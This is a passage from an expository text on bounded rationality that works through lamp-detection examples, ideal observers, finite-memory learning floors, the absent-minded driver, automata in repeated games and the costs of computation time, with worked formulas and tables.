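The agent answers yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Saying yes to a real signal is a *hit*, and saying yes to noise alone is a *false alarm*. If $d' = 1$ and the threshold is midway between the two averages, it is half a standard deviation below the signal average and half a standard deviation above the noise average. The normal distribution then gives a hit rate of about 69 percent and a false alarm rate of about 31 percent. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together, so the agent can get more hits only by accepting more false alarms.

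The false alarm rate is the chance of a positive answer without the signal, and the hit rate is the chance of a positive answer with it. These are the same two numbers as in the lamp example. On the same square, varying the threshold traces a curve from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ through $(0.31, 0.69)$. If the agent may also randomise and reverse its answers, its possible policies cover about 52 percent of the square.

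The best threshold depends on how common signals are and what each outcome is worth. An agent that maximises its expected payoff should say yes when the evidence is at least $\beta$ times as likely with a signal as without one, where

$$\beta = \frac{P(\text{noise})}{P(\text{signal})} \times \frac{\text{gain from being right about noise}}{\text{gain from being right about a signal}}$$

Each gain is the value of the right answer minus the value of the wrong one. With equal spreads, stronger evidence always favors the signal more, and so the rule reduces to a single threshold. Measured from the noise average, in standard deviations, it is

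$$c = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln \beta}{d'}$$

Restricting the programs to thresholds does not hurt the agent here because the evidence varies equally with and without a signal. If it varied less with a signal, an extremely strong reading would more likely be noise. The best policy would then be to answer yes to moderate readings and no to very strong ones. No threshold can produce that policy, so the restriction would lower the agent's performance.

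In airport baggage screening, another of Landy's examples, the rarity of weapons raises the threshold and the harm of missing one lowers it. Suppose a screener has a sensitivity of 1 and one bag in a thousand contains a weapon. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the formula puts her threshold at about 7.4 standard deviations, and she will practically never stop a bag. If missing a weapon is 999 times as bad as a needless search, the two factors in $\beta$ cancel and the threshold drops to 0.5. She then searches 31 percent of the harmless bags and misses 31 percent of the weapons. Changing the threshold cannot lower both rates, because her sensitivity is fixed.

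Whether people set the best threshold is a separate question from how noisy they are. In *The human use of information*, Tanner and Swets (1954) reported two visual detection experiments in which observers tended toward the behavior that maximizes expected gain. Landy reads later evidence as showing that people set the threshold poorly when signals are very rare, as weapons in baggage are, or very common.

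The hit and false-alarm rates are enough to calculate the sensitivity, $d'$, and the threshold, but nothing more. Doubling both the signal strength and the noise leaves $d'$ unchanged, so the rates don't reveal the absolute size of either. They also don't show how much of the noise came from the environment, such as fog, and how much came from the nerves, so a theorist can't use a simple detection experiment to decide where to put the noise in a model.

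### The ideal observer

*Contributions of Ideal Observer Theory to Vision Research* (Geisler, 2010) defines an *ideal observer* as a hypothetical device that performs a perceptual task as well as the available information allows. The observer follows the best policy in the full policy set, where its observations are whatever information reaches it. Its errors come only from limits in that information, because it has all the memory and calculation it needs.

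The classic result is that random variation in photon counts limits how well an observer can detect a spot of light on a lit background. If an area of the background sends 10,000 photons on average, the count has a standard deviation of 100, the square root of the average. If the background is a hundred times brighter, the standard deviation is 1,000, so an ideal observer needs a spot ten times brighter to detect it equally well. Hessel de Vries and Albert Rose derived this square-root law in the 1940s, and later work found that human vision follows it only over a limited range of brightness.

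Geisler argued in 1989 that failing to predict human performance is no reason to reject the ideal observer, because it models the physical limits on performance, not how people perform. The further people fall short of the ideal observer, the more information later stages of processing must be losing.

Geisler also proposed moving the ideal observer along the visual system. In front of the eye, it has all the information in the light, but after the lens and the light-sensitive cells it has only what they pass on. The drop in its performance measures what they lost. Each move shifts the line between environment and machine, so a theorist doesn't have to choose a single place to draw it. In his analysis, many effects that researchers had attributed to nerve cells could come from the stimulus or from the optics and receptors of the eye.

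Geisler acknowledges that the method has a practical limit, because defining an ideal observer requires the probability of every stimulus. An experimenter sets these probabilities in the laboratory, but finding them may be impossible for most everyday tasks.

As *The Bayesian boom* describes, a theorist can also add human limits to the ideal observer one at a time until it performs like people. At first the observer is limited only by its input, and each added limit has to account for some of the remaining gap between its performance and people's.

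### Noise after the choice

*Motor noise* comes between the action the program selects and the action that happens. If $K(a \mid b)$ is the probability of doing $a$ when the program has selected $b$, the theorist multiplies by a second matrix, this time after the policy:

$$G(a \mid s) = \sum_r \sum_b N(r \mid s)\,\pi(b \mid r)\,K(a \mid b)$$

Here too, the theorist has to choose where to put the noise. Motor noise is a bound on the agent if the theorist defines actions as finished movements, but it belongs to the environment if actions are commands to the muscles, where a command sometimes produces the wrong movement.

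Suppose the lamp agent's sensor is perfect but its finger hits the wrong button one time in five. It can no longer press "green" every time, or never, because the finger slips whatever the program selects. The square shrinks toward its center from all sides:

| Source of error | Corners of what remains | Share of the square | Best accuracy, colors equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) | 100% | 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00 |
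| Sensor wrong 20% of the time | (0, 0), (1, 1), (0.2, 0.8), (0.8, 0.2) | 60% | 0.80 |
| Finger wrong 20% of the time | (0.2, 0.2), (0.8, 0.8), (0.2, 0.8), (0.8, 0.2) | 36% | 0.80 |
| Both | (0.2, 0.2), (0.8, 0.8), (0.32, 0.68), (0.68, 0.32) | 21.6% | 0.68 |

The slipping finger removes far more policies than the faulty sensor but does no more harm when the colors are equally common, because the best remaining policy is the same. The number of policies a bound removes is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does. If the lamp is nearly always red, the slipping finger is worse, because an agent can work around a faulty sensor by pressing "red" every time but will still be wrong one time in five if its finger slips.

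One way to separate sensor noise from motor noise is to have the agent press "green" regardless of the lamp, so that any mistakes must come from the finger. The two are harder to separate in more natural tasks. *Context-dependence of deterministic and nondeterministic contributions to closed-loop steering control* attributes most of the noise in people's steering to the visual system's measurement of the steering error, because the noise grew in proportion to the signal. Engineers who model manual tracking, in which a person follows a moving target by hand, have often put all the unexplained variation into one term, "equivalent observation noise". *Visuo‐manual tracking* explains that this term could include true sensory noise, motor noise, irregular timing in how people sample the target, or changes in their method of control. A change in the method of control might be a change of program,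 which would not be a bound.

Motor noise can also depend on the action. A muscle's force varies more as the force grows, so an agent may do better with a gentler movement. It can also do better by changing its aim. Suppose a penalty taker's shots scatter sideways with a standard deviation of half a meter. If he aims half a meter inside the post, 84 percent of his shots stay inside it, and if 90 percent of those beat the goalkeeper, he scores 76 percent of the time. If he aims a full meter inside, 98 percent stay inside the post, and he scores 78 percent of the time even if only 80 percent of those beat the goalkeeper. A player with half the scatter should aim half a meter inside the post, where he scores 88 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent at a full meter.

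People seem to take the scatter in their own movements into account when they aim. *Optimal Compensation for Changes in Task-Relevant Movement Variability* (Trommershäuser, Gepshtein and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people would compensate when the variability of their movements was artificially increased, and found that their aim came close to the best available. The added variability belongs to the environment and the person's own scatter can be treated as part of the machine, but the best aim depends on both.

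### Looking more than once

So far the lamp agent has had one look at each lamp. If the lamp keeps its color for three moments and the agent only has to answer at the third, it can go with the majority of its readings. The majority is right when all three readings are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

The sensor is as noisy as before, but the agent's accuracy has risen from 0.80 to 0.896, and five readings would raise it to 0.942. The effect of sensor noise on accuracy therefore depends on the agent's time and memory. With a perfect sensor, memory would be useless in this task because the last reading would always be right.

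Two readings are no better than one here. Both are right in 64 percent of all cases, and the agent follows them when they agree. They disagree in another 32 percent, where the agent can only guess. Half of those guesses are right, which adds 16 percent and brings the total to 80 percent, the same as with one reading.

The improvement also requires the errors to be independent. If a smear on the sensor makes the first reading wrong and stays there, the other two will be wrong as well, so three readings will be no more accurate than one.

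With graded evidence, the agent can do better by averaging its readings than by taking a vote. Averaging three independent readings multiplies the sensitivity by the square root of three, which raises the hit rate of a detector with $d' = 1$ and a midway threshold from 69 percent to about 81 percent. If the agent first converts each reading to a yes or no and takes the majority, the hit rate reaches only 77 percent, because a vote gives a barely convincing reading the same weight as an overwhelming one. But to average, the agent must store a running total of the evidence rather than just a count of the yes readings.

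## Adding memory limits

Even averaging three readings of a lamp requires the agent to carry a running total from one reading to the next. Sensor noise corrupts the input, while a memory limit restricts how much of the agent's history can affect its later actions.

A machine with finite memory has a finite number of internal states. Its history can affect it only through its current state, so if two histories leave it in the same state, it must treat them alike from then on. The limit therefore rules out every policy that depends on telling those two histories apart.

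The same idea measures how much memory a policy needs. Neyman states in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the smallest machine that can produce a deterministic policy has exactly as many states as the policy has different continuations. He is writing about players in repeated games, but the lamp agent can illustrate the point. One bit of memory was not enough for the policy "press left twice and then right", whatever the lamp shows. If the agent goes on pressing right forever, the full policy is left, left, right, right and so on. After one press, what remains is left, right, right and so on, and after two or more presses it is right forever. The policy therefore has three different continuations and needs three states, while one bit provides only two.

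### Few states, short windows and fading memories

"Limited memory" can also mean that the agent keeps only its last few observations. A *window* over the last $k$ colors of the lamp is a finite-state machine with $2^k$ states, one for each possible sequence. The first color eventually drops out of any window, however long, but a machine with three states can store it forever, using one state for the start and one for each possible first color.

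A memory can also decay. Suppose the lamp agent sees a color once and stores it in one bit, which flips with probability 0.1 at each moment. After $t$ moments the bit is still correct with probability $(1 + 0.8^t)/2$, which is 90 percent after one moment, 66 percent after five and 55 percent after ten.

If the bit is stable but the agent misreads it one time in ten, delay does no harm. The agent can read the bit several times and take the majority result, as it did with the faulty sensor, provided the errors are independent. Rereading a decayed bit does not help because the stored color has changed. A psychologist who writes only that "memory is 90 percent reliable" has not specified which policies are missing, because the figure could describe either misreading or decay.

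In *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024) study agents whose decisions depend on a random subset of their experiences. According to *Selective Memory Equilibrium* (2025), agents who recall only a small subset continue to behave randomly however much experience they accumulate. In this case the randomness comes from the machine, since different memories come to mind on different days. A person who makes different choices on two identical days may therefore be running a deterministic program.

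### The lowest error a small memory allows

In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) determined exactly how much a small memory harms an agent in one of the simplest learning tasks, where the agent has to decide which of two known sources is producing its observations.

Suppose the lamp now flashes red or green at random. Either 80 percent of its flashes are red or 80 percent are green, and the two cases are equally likely at the outset. The agent sees every flash correctly and presses the button for the color it thinks is more common. With unlimited memory, it could count all the flashes, and its error rate would fall toward zero. With $m$ states, its error rate cannot fall below some positive minimum, even if it watches forever.

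In Hellman and Cover's design, the machine moves to a new state after each observation, and its answer depends only on the new state. The rule for changing state may involve chance, but it stays the same over time. Abel and colleagues count states in the same way.

The floor depends on $\gamma$, which compares the strongest evidence an observation can give for one source with the strongest it can give for the other. A red flash is four times as likely from a lamp that favors red as from one that favors green. A green flash is a quarter as likely. So $\gamma = 4 \div \tfrac{1}{4} = 16$. If the two sources have probabilities $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ at the outset, the lowest long-run error is

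$$P^* = \frac{2\sqrt{\pi_0 \pi_1 \gamma^{m-1}} - 1}{\gamma^{m-1} - 1}$$

When the two sources are equally likely, this simplifies to $1/(1 + \gamma^{(m-1)/2})$. For the lamp it is $1/(1 + 4^{m-1})$, which gives 0.20 with two states, 0.059 with three and 0.015 with four. The formula applies only if neither source is initially more than $\gamma^{m-1}$ times as likely as the other. Otherwise, the agent does best to ignore the lamp and always give the more likely answer.

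Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, explain where the floor comes from. For each state, compare how often the machine is in it when the lamp favors red with how often it is there when the lamp favors green. A reliable "red" state has a high ratio and a reliable "green" state a low one. With the states in order of this ratio, Hellman and Cover showed that each is at most $\gamma$ times the one before, because a single observation can supply only so much evidence. The highest ratio is therefore at most $\gamma^{m-1}$ times the lowest. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the error rates for the two kinds of lamp, it follows that

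$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \ge \frac{1}{\gamma^{m-1}}$$

When the two error rates are equal, the odds of a wrong answer are at least 1 to $\gamma^{(m-1)/2}$. For the flashing lamp, this bound is 1 to $4^{m-1}$, as in the formula.

### Why the machine needs a coin

An obvious three-state machine is a counter with the states "red", "undecided" and "green". Each flash moves it one step toward the flash's color, unless it is already at that end. In the long run it spends 4/21 of its time in the undecided state, where it must still press one of the two buttons. Its average error is 1/7 (0.143), far above the floor of 0.059.

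Hellman and Cover's remedy is to make the end states hard to leave. The machine leaves an end state only if the flash is the opposite color and a coin heavily biased toward tails comes up heads. If the coin comes up heads one time in a hundred, the machine spends nearly all its time in the end states, mostly the correct one, and its error drops to 0.060.

Making heads still rarer brings the error closer to 0.059, but no coin reaches it. If the coin never comes up heads, the machine stays forever at the end to which the first flash sent it, and is wrong 20 percent of the time. This problem therefore has no best three-state machine, only an endless series of slightly better ones. (Russell and Subramanian's chess computer avoids the difficulty because it has finitely many programs.)

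The low error also takes a long time to reach. If the coin lands heads one time in a hundred, a machine at the wrong end stays there for 125 flashes on average. The formula gives the long-run error, so it is of little use for a goalkeeper who has only one run-up to watch.

The way a machine uses its states matters as much as how many it has. This table gives the long-run error for the flashing lamp:

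| States | Floor, with a coin | Counter without a coin | Window of recent flashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 (1 flash) |
| 4 | 0.015 | 0.059 | 0.200 (2 flashes) |
| 8 | 0.00006 | 0.004 | 0.104 (3 flashes) |
| 32 | about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ | about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.058 (5 flashes) |

A window needs 32 states to do about as well as a three-state machine with a coin. It uses its memory to store the exact order of recent flashes, which is irrelevant to the question.

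### What a clock adds

The error floor disappears if the agent can consult a clock that takes up none of its memory. Berg and colleagues describe a four-state machine that Thomas Cover published before his work with Hellman. One bit stores the machine's current guess, and the other stores whether a run of one color is still unbroken. The machine tests alternately for a run of reds and a run of greens, and changes its guess only when it finds the whole run. The clock marks when each test starts and ends, and the required runs slowly get longer.

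If the lamp favors red and a run must be ten flashes long, ten reds in a row have a probability of about 11 percent, and ten greens about one in ten million. As the required runs lengthen, the agent keeps finding runs of the right color but eventually stops finding runs of the wrong one, so its error tends to zero. Jack Koplowitz later showed that three states are enough.

The clock is effectively extra memory, because a machine without one has to use some of its states to count flashes. For this reason, Berg and colleagues restrict their survey to machines whose rules do not change with time. A theorist who models a person with a small memory must also decide whether that person can look at a clock or write on a notepad. The notepad can be treated as part of the environment, with writing as an action and reading as an observation, but the agent will then produce behavior that its internal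 states alone could not support.

More time can also make up for missing memory, though sometimes the time needed grows exponentially. Berg and colleagues describe a result by Ran Raz about learning a hidden string of $d$ binary digits. Each observation names a random set of positions in the string and tells the agent whether the sum of the digits there is odd or even. An agent that can store about $d$ observations, which takes about $d^2$ bits, can solve them as simultaneous equations. An agent that can store little more than the answer can wait for observations that name a single position, but these are exponentially rare. Raz proved that any agent with fewer than $d^2/25$ bits needs at least $2^{d/25}$ observations. For a string of 1,000 digits, an agent with less than 40,000 bits of memory needs more than a trillion observations, while one with about a million bits needs only around a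 thousand.

### The absent-minded driver

The coin in Hellman and Cover's machine changes the agent's internal state, but memory limits can also make it worth randomising the action itself. The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). Before leaving a bar, a driver plans his route home along a highway. The second exit takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. He cannot tell the exits apart and knows that he will not remember whether he has already passed one.

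This driver has only one internal state and makes the same observation at both exits, so a deterministic program must take the same action at both. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1. To get home he would have to continue once and then exit, which his machine cannot do.

If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, he gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$. His expected utility is

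$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

If the absent-minded driver flips a fair coin at each exit to decide whether to continue, his expected payoff is 1.25. Continuing with probability $p = 2/3$ is optimal and raises it to $4/3$. A single bit of memory, enough to record that he has passed an exit, would give him 4.

The noisy lamp agent always had a best policy at a corner of its square, because utility changed at a constant rate along any straight line. The driver's policies also form a square, whose sides are the chances of continuing at the first and second exits. With one state he can use only the diagonal, where the two chances are equal. He must pass the first exit to reach the second, so the two chances multiply, and his utility along the diagonal is a curve that peaks between the corners. If policies had to assign one definite action to each history, this peak would be excluded and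 the driver's best result would be 1.

The driver has to randomise afresh at each exit. If he tosses a coin once in the bar to decide between always exiting and always continuing, his expected payoff is an average of 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed 1. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomising along the way can beat every deterministic plan only if the agent may come to the same decision twice on one journey without being able to tell, a condition they call *absentmindedness*. Forgetting an earlier observation is not enough. They credit the result to Isbell (1957).

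A finite-state machine without a clock is absentminded in this sense if it runs long enough, because it must eventually return to an earlier state. This is why a coin can help Hellman and Cover's machine. A clock lets the machine distinguish every moment from every other, and Berg and colleagues note that the best rule is then deterministic.

The driver is better known for a puzzle about changing his mind. Suppose he plans to continue at each exit with probability 2/3 and then finds himself at an exit. He always reaches the first exit but reaches the second only two times in three, so Piccione and Rubinstein have him believe with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. If he now recalculates the best probability of continuing from here on, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3, though he has learned nothing and still wants the same things.

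Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the bar and at the exit differ but are not inconsistent. The result depends on what the driver thinks he is choosing at the exit. The figure of 1/3 comes from assuming that changing his mind now changes what he does at both exits. If he treats his behavior at the other exit as fixed at 2/3, continuing and exiting are both worth 1.6 to him, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues instead that theorists should never model two successive decisions as indistinguishable. The puzzle matters less for bounded optimality, because the designer compares whole programs before the journey starts, and the best program for this machine continues with probability 2/3.

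### Is the randomness free?

In *Why Be Random?*, Icard (2019) uses the link with memory to answer an old objection to acting at random. According to Bayesian decision theory, the expected utility of tossing a coin between two actions is the weighted average of their utilities. This average cannot exceed the larger of the two, so a coin is useful only for breaking ties. Icard points out that randomising can be strictly better only when some mixture is worth more than the weighted average of the policies it mixes. The driver's policies meet this condition. Always continuing is worth 1 and always exiting is worth 0, so their average, weighted 2/3 to 1/3, is 2/3, but continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit is worth 4/3.

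Icard concludes that a randomising device provably helps an agent with finite memory, even if that agent is ideal in every other way and can work out the best course of action without effort. People may also act unpredictably to outwit an opponent, or because the best option they have found happens to involve a coin. The argument from memory applies even when there is no opponent and no doubt about what is best. However, it does not imply that every agent with a small memory benefits. In the flashing-lamp task, an agent with two memory states already reaches the floor without a coin.

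He assumes that the randomising device uses none of the agent's resources, which critics of the earlier work on finite memory had questioned. A digital computer has no natural source of randomness, so it may need extra memory to generate random numbers. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, lists this among the main objections to randomised rules and calculates how much extra memory a deterministic machine needs to compensate. For any given problem, a fixed number of extra bits is always enough, however large the memory already is. For the flashing lamp, one extra bit is enough. A deterministic counter with six states has an error of 0.015, which a randomised one with four states can approach but not reach.

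*On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) seems to conflict with this result, because it proves that the saving can be arbitrarily large. For any number of states, there is a problem on which every deterministic machine of that size does little better than guessing, while a two-state machine with a coin is almost always right. Both results are true because the number of extra bits depends on the problem. Hellman's result applies to a fixed problem as memory grows, while the joint result applies to the worst problem for a fixed amount of memory.

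A coin can serve as a timer for a machine with few states. Suppose a lamp flashes red on average either once in 100 flashes or once in 1,000, and green otherwise, and an agent has to decide which rate is correct. A two-state machine that follows the last flash is wrong almost half the time, because it forgets each red flash as soon as a green one arrives. A better two-state machine moves to "often red" at each red flash, then tosses a biased coin at each green flash and leaves that state only on heads, which has a chance of about 1 in 316. It therefore stays in "often red" for about 300 flashes after a red one, which is longer than the usual gap between reds at the higher rate but shorter than the gap at the lower rate. Its error falls to about 24 percent. A deterministic machine would need extra states to measure the same delay.

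A deterministic machine can also get rare events from its observations, for instance by waiting for a long run of one color. As Berg and colleagues explain, it then needs states to track the run. Whether a coin flip requires extra memory therefore depends on the machine. The noise in an animal's nervous system may be a source of randomness that takes few resources, if the program can use it. A theorist who models a deterministic computer should count the states it uses to imitate a coin.

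### Counting to the last round

The results so far concern one agent in fixed surroundings, where extra memory cannot lower the best available score. Extra memory can lower that score when agents choose their programs in response to one another, as in Neyman's theorem about the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two players play a game for 100 rounds. Each gets 3 points in a round where both cooperate and 1 point in a round where both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 4 points and the other gets 0. Players with unlimited memory both betray in round 100, since nobody can punish them afterwards. Cooperating in round 99 therefore earns no reward in round 100, so they betray in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

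Now suppose each player is a finite automaton with at least two states but no more than 99. Both run a two-state program that cooperates until the other player betrays and then betrays forever. They cooperate throughout and get 300 each. A player who first betrays in round 99 gets 299: 294 from the first 98 rounds, then 4, then 1. Betraying earlier gives a lower total. Only a player who first betrays in round 100 does better, with 301, and that requires a machine that can count to 100. If the other player keeps cooperating, a smaller machine returns to an earlier state by round 100, so if it has cooperated until then, it will go on cooperating. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium.

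Neyman's result is much stronger, because it also covers machines with more than enough states to count the rounds. *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) requires only that some bound exists, "possibly very large". The later *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* gives sizes for two-player games. Both machines may have at least as many states as there are rounds, as long as the bound on one of them grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. As the game gets longer, the average payoffs possible in equilibrium approach every feasible combination that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. These combinations include full cooperation and many less cooperative outcomes, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible without predicting it.

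In a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, a memory advantage can be decisive, but only if it is huge. Penalty kicks are roughly such a contest, since the goalkeeper wants to match the kicker's direction and the kicker wants to avoid a match. If the two face each other indefinitely and the kicker has $n$ states, he can draw up a random list of $n$ directions before the first kick and repeat it forever. Neyman's chapter presents Elchanan Ben-Porath's theorem that, for large $n$, this protects the kicker against any goalkeeper whose number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with $n$. Such a goalkeeper has too little memory to exploit the many lists the kicker might be using. With exponentially many states, the goalkeeper can find the pattern and eventually match nearly every kick.

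The number of states is also only one way to measure the size of a machine. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) matches a finite automaton against a finite perceptron, a simple kind of artificial neuron that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Each machine can play some strategies that the other cannot, so neither simply has more memory. A theorist therefore cannot account for replacing one with the other by adjusting a single number.

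### Learning agents smaller than their worlds

Abel and colleagues' definition of a bounded agent, which comes from reinforcement learning, counts a neural network's weights as part of the agent's memory, along with its record of the current game. A network with a million 32-bit weights can then have up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ states. By Hellman and Cover's formula, a machine that could use that many states in any way would have almost no error on the flashing lamp. If a real network does worse, the reason is that its learning rule restricts how it moves among its states, not that it has too few. Most conceivable update rules are not in its program space.

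Abel and colleagues also use the number of states to define when a bounded agent has stopped learning. In one of their two senses, an agent has converged when the smallest number of states needed to describe its future behavior can no longer fall. The three-state lamp machine whose coin never comes up heads converges at the first flash, because it then gives the same answer forever, which takes only one state to describe. If the coin comes up heads even very rarely, the machine always needs all three states. By this definition it has converged from the start, even though it will keep changing its answer from time to time.

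The flashing lamp can illustrate why the never-ending learners that Lewandowski and colleagues study should stay ready to change their conclusions. Suppose the color that the lamp flashes more often switches with probability 0.01 before each flash. The three-state machine whose coin lands heads one time in a hundred, which came so close to the error floor when the lamp never changed, is now wrong about 39 percent of the time. By the time it gives up an old answer, the lamp has often switched again. If the coin lands heads about one time in three, the same machine is wrong only 12 percent of the time.

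A larger memory could help here by letting the agent store more evidence before it changes its answer, but the agent may still act too late. Timing also depends on the number of processing steps before each action, which is the limit in Ghugare and colleagues' theorem. The two limits can interact because an agent with a small memory may have to recompute every answer and therefore respond too late.

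## Adding the time that computation takes

A lamp agent that needs a whole moment to process a color can respond, at best, to the previous moment's color, even if its sensor and memory are perfect. At the first moment it has no earlier color to respond to, so it presses its program's default button.

An agent that needs $d$ moments to compute must treat two histories alike if they differ only in their last $d$ observations. This rules out many policies, however much memory the agent has. With a delay of one moment, the lamp agent has no observation to use at the first press, one of two colors at the second, and one of four pairs of colors at the third. Over three moments it can therefore tell apart seven cases instead of 14, which leaves $2^7 = 128$ of the 16,384 deterministic policies. A delay of two moments leaves 16.

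Delay also uses memory, because the machine has to store each color while processing it. If processing a color takes two moments and the machine starts on a new one every moment, it needs four internal states just to hold the two colors in progress.

### When the lamp changes in the meantime

The harm a delay does depends on how the world changes during it. Suppose the lamp changes color with probability 0.1 at each moment, and the agent has to press the button for the color now showing. If it acts on a reading one moment old, it is right 90 percent of the time. A reading two moments old is still right if the lamp has changed twice or not at all, which has a probability of $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. After $d$ moments, the probability that the reading is right is $(1 + 0.8^d)/2$, the same as when the lamp stays fixed and the stored bit flips with probability 0.1 per moment.

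Delay and sensor noise combine. If the sensor also errs 20 percent of the time, a press based on a reading two moments old is right when the reading was correct and still applies, or when it was wrong and the lamp has since changed to match it:

$$0.8 \times 0.82 + 0.2 \times 0.18 = 0.692$$

A program may be able to reduce sensor error by computing for longer, but the lamp then has more time to change before the program acts. Suppose a quick program acts on the raw reading after one moment and is right 74 percent of the time. A slower program spends a second moment cleaning up the reading, which halves the sensor's error rate to 10 percent, and is right 75.6 percent of the time. With the same machine but a lamp that changes with probability 0.2 per moment, the quick program is right 68 percent of the time and the slower one only 64 percent.

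If the agent can predict the changes, the delay may do no harm. For example, if the lamp alternates between red and green at every moment, an agent with a one-moment delay can press the button for the opposite of the color it last saw and be right every time after the first press. Similarly, a goalkeeper's slow nerves matter less when the ball is already in flight than when the kicker changes his mind at the last step.

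### Being idle and being late

In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) distinguish two losses that slow computation causes. One comes from inaction, when the agent follows a default behavior because it has not finished choosing an action. The other comes from delay, when the chosen action responds to an old state of the world.

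Suppose the lamp agent takes two moments to make each decision, works on one decision at a time, and repeats its last press while it computes. With a perfect sensor and a lamp that changes with probability 0.1, its new presses are right 82 percent of the time. The repeated presses are based on readings three moments old and are right 76 percent of the time, so the average is 79 percent. If the agent does nothing while it computes, it presses correctly at only 41 percent of moments.

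A second processor removes the inaction. If the two processors start one moment apart, one finishes at every moment, and the agent is right 82 percent of the time. More processors of the same speed cannot improve this, because each decision still takes two moments. Riemer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With enough staggered processes, the loss from inaction per unit of time tends to zero, but the loss from delay remains unless the environment is deterministic. The number of processes needed grows in proportion to the time each decision takes. They tested the method on a real-time simulation of Game Boy games, including Pokémon and Tetris, and could use models several orders of magnitude larger than earlier approaches allowed.

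Saying that an agent takes two moments to decide does not fully specify its bound, because an agent with two processors is a different machine from an agent with one, even if both take that long. The theorist also has to specify what the agent does while it is deciding and whether its decisions can overlap. For people, whether decisions can overlap is a question for experiment.

### Three rules and three kinds of time pressure

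The lamp agent had only one or two ways to compute its answer. When a machine has several, Russell and Subramanian show how a designer can find the best choice for a simple class of machines. Their machine faces a series of separate episodes, each ending when it acts. It has a stock of decision rules, each with a run time $t_i$ and a quality $q_i$, the expected reward from the action it recommends. A program is a list of rules to run in order. When time runs out or the list ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule it has completed, or gets no reward if it has completed none.

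Their example has three rules: one takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, another takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. A perfectly rational agent restricted to the same recommendations would get 0.7 immediately. The best the machine can do depends on how time affects the reward.

With a *fixed deadline* at time $t_d$, the value of a program is the quality of the best rule it finishes in time:

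$$V = \max\{\, q_i : t_1 + \dots + t_i \le t_d \,\}$$

If the deadline is at 6 seconds, the 5-second rule is best, with a value of 0.5. Running the 2-second rule first would delay the 5-second rule's answer until 7 seconds, so only the 2-second rule's answer, worth 0.2, would be ready in time. Russell and Subramanian proved that in this case the best single rule that fits within the deadline is a bounded-optimal program.

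With a *fixed time cost* $c$ per second, the machine runs its whole list and pays for all of it:

$$V = \max_i q_i - c \sum_i t_i$$

The theorem is again that a single rule is optimal, here the one with the highest $q_i - c\,t_i$. With a time penalty of $c = 0.05$ per second, the three rules are worth 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so the 7-second rule is best. Each rule gains 0.1 per second of run time, so the 7-second rule is best at any penalty below 0.1, and above that no rule is worth running. Russell and Subramanian regard a constant penalty as an approximation for short waits, such as keeping a taxi waiting, because utilities have a finite range and so losses can't continue at the same rate forever.

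A list of several rules becomes useful when the deadline is uncertain. Let $T_i$ be the time at which the $i$th rule on the list finishes, $Q_i$ the best quality completed by then, and $P(t)$ the probability that the deadline comes by time $t$. The value of a program with $m$ rules is

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[P(T_{i+1}) - P(T_i)\right] Q_i$$

where $P(T_{m+1})$ counts as 1. Each term is the probability that the deadline falls after one rule finishes and before the next one does, multiplied by the quality available in that interval. If the deadline is equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds, the 5-second rule alone is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The 2-second rule followed by the 5-second rule gives 0.2 for deadlines between 2 and 7 seconds and 0.5 for later ones, which is also worth $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$.

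| Program (run times of its rules) | Deadline at 6 s | Cost of 0.05 per second | Deadline uniform over 0–10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 5 s | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 s | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 2 s, then 5 s | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 2 s, then 7 s | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 5 s, then 7 s | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 2 s, then 5 s, then 7 s | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |

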